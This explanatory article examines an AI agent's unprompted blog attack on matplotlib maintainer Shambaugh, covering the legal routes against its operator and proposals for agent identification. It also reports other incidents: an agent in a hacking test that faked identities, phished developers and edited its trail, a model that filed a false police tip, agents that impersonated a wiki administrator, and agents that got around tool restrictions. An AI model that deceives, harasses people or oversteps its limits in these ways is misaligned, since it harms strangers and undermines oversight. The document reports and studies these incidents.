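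In the two suits that Volokh counted in June, the plaintiffs say that AI summaries overstated the allegations in real documents, whereas earlier plaintiffs had mostly complained of complete inventions. The Gatekeeping post is similar, because MJ Rathbun also started from real material (Shambaugh's contributions and his closing comment) and exaggerated what it meant. Volokh notes that such claims are common against newspapers, so courts have plenty of precedents.

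A Tennessee case may bear more closely on the operator's liability. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) reported on 20 November that a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case was testing how the law treats AI-generated content, though it is unclear how far the case has progressed. Legal experts in The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* (2025) had already suggested that users, as well as developers and platforms, could be liable, depending on how much a human was involved. The operator's hands-off approach would then help them in court, which gives operators an unfortunate incentive to supervise their agents less.

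### Why Shambaugh could not simply sue GitHub

GitHub is easy to find and could pay damages, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects it. Under Section 230, a court may not treat a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. US courts have applied this even when the website's operator knew about the defamatory material and left it up. GitHub hosted the Gatekeeping post but didn't write any of it, so a defamation suit against the company would almost certainly fail.

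European law gives hosts less protection. It protects a passive host only until someone notifies it of an obvious legal violation and it fails to act, according to a University of Technology Sydney article on a German ruling against Google (UTS, 2026). In that case, Google's AI summary had linked some publishing companies to a warning about a different firm. Google argued that it was passing on other people's content, and lost. A European victim of an agent like MJ Rathbun might therefore get a post removed by complaining to the host if the violation was obvious, but speculation about a maintainer's insecurity might not meet that standard.

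The operator might also invoke Section 230 by arguing that the agent was the "someone else" who provided the post, but this is unlikely to work. The law defines the provider of content as a person or entity responsible for creating it "in whole or in part", and an agent is probably not a person or an entity. The operator chose the software, gave it a personality and told it to blog, which looks like partial responsibility. Companies whose models write text face a similar problem. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of Volokh's discussion, Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh reports that Goldberg, an expert on tort law, largely agrees that companies supplying language models are more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms.

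### How a court could find the operator

GitHub's terms of service forbid software from registering its own account. They allow "machine accounts" for automated work if a person sets up the account, accepts the terms, gives a valid email address and takes responsibility for what the machine does. If the operator followed these rules, they accepted responsibility for crabby-rathbun's actions when they set up its account. But the terms are an agreement between GitHub and its user, so Shambaugh can't sue to enforce them. They also don't require the user to give GitHub a real name.

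Section 230 protects GitHub from liability, but it doesn't excuse the company from giving evidence. A victim could use the courts to identify an operator in roughly these steps:

1. File a lawsuit against an unnamed defendant, usually called John Doe.
2. Ask the court for a subpoena ordering GitHub to disclose the account's email address and the internet addresses that its owner used to log in.
3. Wait while the account holder, whom GitHub or the plaintiff notifies, decides whether to object, which they can do without revealing their name.
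4. If the court allows the disclosure, send further subpoenas to the email company or internet provider to connect those records with a person.

Payment records might be more useful for identifying the operator than an email address, which anyone can get under a false name. The agent wrote about its access to OpenRouter, so somebody may have paid for that with a card. The operator took some trouble to stay anonymous and could have used a prepaid card and hidden their internet address, but they would have had to avoid mistakes with every service the agent used. Experts told MIT Technology Review that there is no infrastructure for tracing agents to their owners, which is true in general, but an agent that uses commercial accounts still leaves ordinary records.

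The main obstacle is legal, because the US Constitution protects anonymous speech and courts don't identify a speaker just because someone sues. Under the test in *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey case that many courts follow, the plaintiff must specify the statements, produce evidence for each element of the claim, and persuade the judge that the need for the name outweighs the speaker's right to anonymity. The weaknesses in Shambaugh's case could therefore keep him from learning who the operator is.

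*Doe v. Cahill* (2005) shows how an attempt by Shambaugh to identify the operator could fail. An anonymous blogger had written that a Delaware town councilman was paranoid and showed "obvious mental deterioration". The state's supreme court decided that readers would take this as opinion and refused to order the blogger's identity disclosed. The Gatekeeping post's remarks about Shambaugh's insecurity are milder. If the agent had falsely written that he took bribes to reject code, a judge would be far more likely to order disclosure.

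Courts have not settled whether an agent's posts deserve the same protection. The operator said they neither wrote nor read the attack, so it is unclear whose anonymous speech a court would be protecting. If the operator claimed the post as their own speech to stay anonymous, they would undermine that denial. They could avoid this by arguing that people have a right to publish through software, as they do through a ghostwriter.

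Delay and expense also make a lawsuit harder. Companies delete login records, sometimes within months, and the operator may have deleted the agent's machine. Many states have laws against suits meant to silence critics, and some, including California's, make a plaintiff who loses at an early stage pay the defendant's legal fees. Shambaugh could spend a lot of money to identify someone who lives abroad or can't pay him.

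### Proposals to identify agents and their owners

Shambaugh used The Shamblog to call for rules on AI identification, operator liability and traceability, with platforms enforcing them. He asked, "Without identity, who would we punish or know to ignore?" and argued that reputation keeps people honest only if others know who they are.

A label marking the account as an AI would have made no difference in this case, because MJ Rathbun's website already had one. Such a label mainly helps readers, who can discount an attack once they know that software wrote it. Shambaugh's difficulty was that he couldn't trace the label to a person.

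Before the attack, researchers had designed ways to link an agent to its operator. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that others could use to look up information about it, such as past incidents. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues adapted the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. Their agent carries three digital credentials, which identify the user, identify the agent, and record what the user has allowed the agent to do. A website could check these before accepting a post and refuse an agent that had no permission to publish.

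Claims Journal reports that in July 2026 Delaware officials proposed the AIC, a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. This could give victims a registered entity to sue. But people often form companies to protect their own money, and an operator might do the same with an AIC that holds no money. A victim would gain little unless the law also required insurance or kept the owner liable for carelessness.

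Traceability would harm some people who have done nothing wrong. Some programmers contribute under false names because they fear an employer, a stalker or a government. Even a rule that applied only to agents would affect them, because an agent can claim to be human, and a platform that wanted to catch it would have to check everyone. A platform or a separate organisation could instead hold the owner's name privately and release it only under a court order. This would protect anonymity better, though the holder could leak the names or a government could demand them.

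An operator who runs an open model on their own computer and rents a server in a country with weak enforcement could ignore an identity rule. The rule could still work on popular platforms, because they control who has an account. MJ Rathbun needed GitHub to submit code to matplotlib and to post its link where the maintainers would see it, even if it could have published its blog elsewhere.

Platforms could also give victims some help without revealing anyone's name. GitHub could require the owner of each machine account to keep a working contact address. It could then forward complaints to that address and suspend the account if nobody answered within a day or two.

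## Have other AI agents done similar things to people since?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have documented another AI agent publishing an attack on a named person's character that nobody had asked for. But agents have pressured, impersonated and misled people in other ways. In July, one agent used false identities to press an open-source maintainer to accept its code. The attack on Shambaugh therefore looks like an unusual form of a more general problem, in which agents do things to strangers without being asked to.

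### Was Shambaugh the first target?

In his first Shamblog post about the episode, Shambaugh called it a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild". Misaligned behaviour conflicts with what a system's makers or users intended, and in that broad sense his case wasn't the first. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot searched the web for Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, and told him he was a threat to its security and privacy. But von Hagen had asked for its opinion of him, and only he saw the answer until he posted it.

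A less obvious predecessor happened in January 2026, a month before the matplotlib case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real system during a security test. The test's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the model online. Anthropic didn't discover this until August, so Shambaugh couldn't have known about it.

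His claim is easier to defend if it means that no agent had previously researched a person and published an attack on them unasked. No earlier example has come to light. But this depends on the operator's denial that they ordered the post. If they did order it, the case is an example of a person using a bot for harassment, which people have long done, as J. Nathan Matias (2026), a Cornell University researcher who studies online behaviour, points out.

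### Another maintainer under pressure

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times and found that in 10 of the runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, running without some of its safeguards against misuse, took the other two. The Decoder reports that the incident happened on 25–28 July 2026 and involved seven models, so five of them took no such action.

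In the most serious run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agent also sent developers phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up access or information.

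The agent in the British test closely resembled MJ Rathbun. Both wanted a project to accept their code, and both looked into the people who could refuse it. MJ Rathbun had also suggested resubmitting its blocked PySCF change from a different account. But MJ Rathbun's code was harmless and its website identified it as an AI, whereas the agent in the British test hid what it was. Its invented identities would have looked to the maintainer like ordinary people asking for a merge, which is harder to recognise and resist than an angry blog post.

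The British case also supports the idea that an agent can treat a maintainer as an obstacle. The pressure had an obvious purpose, and there is no report that a combative personality file prompted it. However, AISI had given its agents a hacking task, so they were supposed to attack something, and their failure was choosing real targets. An agent assigned to fix bugs would have to stray much further from its task to deceive a maintainer.

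AISI declared a security incident after its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. In a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI called it "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action". AISI found no evidence of harm, though the maintainer presumably lost some time.

Like Shambaugh, AISI described its case as a first. The Decoder reports AISI's view that risks from AI autonomy and deception had never before appeared so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Both claims can be true, because MJ Rathbun did not pretend to be human. AISI also had better evidence than Shambaugh, because it had written the agents' instructions itself.

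### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, a week before the British incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 entered an invented tip in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, near the street named on the page and at around the same time, and asked the police to get in touch.

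Anthropic was having the model make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. Nobody had told it to contact the police, but on a page that asks the public for information about a murder, sending a tip is an obvious task to think of. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but Anthropic acknowledged that they "did not rule out form submissions".

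The word "destructive" more naturally suggests deleting or breaking something, though a false witness statement is arguably destructive too. The rule was too vague to prevent the harm, as was "Don't be an asshole" in MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md. A ban on submitting forms would have been easier to apply, and the software could have enforced it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, lists four kinds of unintended action: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching pages. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

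Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The tip doesn't fit that explanation well, because nothing was blocking the model. The model more likely treated a real form as an exercise and wrote the kind of text that people enter in such forms. Haiku 4.5 was among the Claude models that scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail test, but that good result didn't protect against this quite different mistake.

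The tip named no suspect, but a detective who believed it might have wasted hours looking for a witness who didn't exist. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. The police didn't explain why, and Anthropic had no part in stopping the tip.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, closer to three months. For most of that time, nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip, so a daily list of the forms its agents had submitted would have helped much more than quicker reporting. The police could hardly have caught the problem themselves, because the tip read like a message from a member of the public.

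Rosenberg (2026) reported in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that Philadelphia police officials met Anthropic's representatives. According to Fortune, Anthropic also briefed the White House, notified every government agency involved and said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

### An impersonated administrator and an argumentative email

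Two other cases are less similar to the attack on Shambaugh. In the first, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks together. On 26 May they began making some edits under the name of one of the site's administrators, a real person. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), one method was to register an almost identical username with a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e". Why they used the administrator's name is unknown. They didn't criticise the administrator, but other people could have blamed him or her for what the agents wrote.

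MacDonald (2026) notes in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident when Reuters reported it in early September. Moody thinks OpenAI had known for months. He also objects to calling such agents "rogue", because the word treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. One of those issues is surely who was supposed to contain the agents, which in the German and Philadelphia cases was the company that had set them to work.

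In a second, milder case, an agent calling itself Kudzu emailed reporters at 404 Media in late August to disagree with one of their articles. In the subject line, it disputed their statement that nobody can know whether an agent acted autonomously, and offered itself as a counterexample. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) doesn't identify the article, but 404 Media had made that point about the matplotlib case. According to the email, Kudzu's creator had told it to earn money and had spent $147.17 on computing, but it had earned nothing.

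Koebler found the email long and senseless. It also couldn't prove its point, since a person could have written it or told the agent to write it. But 404 Media had received many such messages in recent weeks, including pitches for an AI record label and for a $399 check of the site's AI crawler settings. Agents may therefore often bother strangers, even if they rarely attack them.

| Case (2026) | Who ran the agent | Was a person targeted? | Was it ordered? | How it came out | Who answered for it |
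|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib, February | Anonymous operator | Yes, by name | Operator denies it | Shambaugh saw the post | Operator, anonymously |
| German wiki, May | OpenAI | Impersonated, not attacked | No sign of it | Reuters | OpenAI, after the report |
| Philadelphia tip, July | Anthropic | No named person | No | Anthropic found it after 72 days | Anthropic |
| British test, July | AISI | Yes, a maintainer | No | Network monitoring | AISI |
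| Kudzu email, August | Unnamed individual | Reporters, mildly | Unclear | Reporters received it | Nobody |

The matplotlib case is harder to resolve than the others, even though the July incidents involved more serious deception. An institution that runs agents has records to search and a reputation to protect, while a private operator can stay silent. Shambaugh learned about his case within hours but never found out who was behind it. The Philadelphia police heard nothing for 81 days, but they then had a company to complain to and met with its staff.

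### Does research on teams of agents explain any of this?

Researchers have mostly studied how agents treat one another rather than how they treat strangers. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that behaves responsibly alone still does so in a team. For each of five Claude models, they gave the same work to single agents and to teams.

One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would still bring the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and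 catching cases, and the researchers scored safety by the share of sepsis cases caught.

Each team had eight coders and a manager that divided the work into eight parts. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable model, scored 59 percentage points lower on safety than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

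In a second task, agents built a news recommender and had to trade off views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals. Teams using Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent, but the difference was smaller for most of the newer models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a psychology term for people doing less when others could act instead. They had a model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for the three behaviours.

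This is reasonable evidence for their explanation, though attempting to fix the software is so closely tied to the final score that it was bound to account for some of the gap. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with power to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone.

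Little of this applies directly to MJ Rathbun. The agents in the experiment shared a goal and never dealt with a stranger. The lone agent was also safer, so diffusion of responsibility among agents can't explain why MJ Rathbun, working alone, attacked someone. Mythos Preview's results are more useful because they show that a model's behavior in one arrangement doesn't reliably predict its behavior in another. A company that tests a model with one user at a time may learn little about how the model will treat a maintainer who rejects its code.

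The safety lead's success also suggests that someone needs both the authority to prevent harm and the job of looking for it. MJ Rathbun's operator had the authority but had told the agent not to ask.

*Agents of Chaos*, the study of OpenClaw agents, is closer to the matplotlib setting. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, researchers spent several weeks trying to make autonomous agents misbehave in a live laboratory, and recorded agents obeying people they shouldn't have and damaging systems. But those researchers were looking for weaknesses, while Shambaugh had only closed a pull request.

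### How common is it?

On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack, the researcher Matias asked on the social network Mastodon for examples of AI agents being used for harassment and intimidation, and asked whether anyone was collecting them. He linked only to Shambaugh's case. He expected both directed and unintentional harassment to become more common, but his request suggests that he had no count of existing cases.

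The AI Incident Database collects cases of harm involving AI and lists the matplotlib attack as incident 1373, with six reports. But it can include only what somebody reports, and nobody would report the closed pull request left behind when an agent accepts a rejection and moves on to another project. MJ Rathbun itself did not attack anyone after later rejections, and any collection of striking cases would leave those rejections out.

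Some attacks must be missing too. MJ Rathbun posted a link where Shambaugh would see it, but another target might never find a hostile post, or might assume a person wrote it. The maintainer in the British test could easily have kept thinking that unusually pushy people wanted a change merged.

The possible rates therefore vary widely. Suppose, for illustration, that maintainers have rejected agents' work a million times since February. If the attack on Shambaugh was the only one, the rate is one in a million. If the public hears about only one attack in a hundred, the rate is one in 10,000. At the first rate, his case would be a freak event, but at the second, a project that rejected 1,000 agents a year could expect an attack about once a decade.

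AISI's figures at least include the runs in which nothing went wrong. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. But the runs were of a hacking challenge, and nearly all the actions came from one model, so it would be a mistake to apply this rate to agents that fix bugs.

Anthropic has run a much larger search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts. It widened the search after an initial scan of about 141,000 missed one of the four break-ins by its models. It first filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found the same four break-ins and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

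That is reassuring about break-ins, but Anthropic published the result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the Philadelphia tip. Either the tip was not in the collection, or it was not counted as comparable to a break-in. A search for one kind of harm can easily miss another, and a malicious blog post is more like a false tip than a hacked server. Nobody can run even this kind of search on OpenClaw agents, because their records are on their operators' own computers.

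Researchers could still make a partial count from GitHub's public record. They could take a random sample of closed pull requests from accounts that identify themselves as agents, then check what each account posted over the next week. This would miss agents that pose as people and attacks published on other sites, but it would include agents that didn't attack anyone after a rejection.
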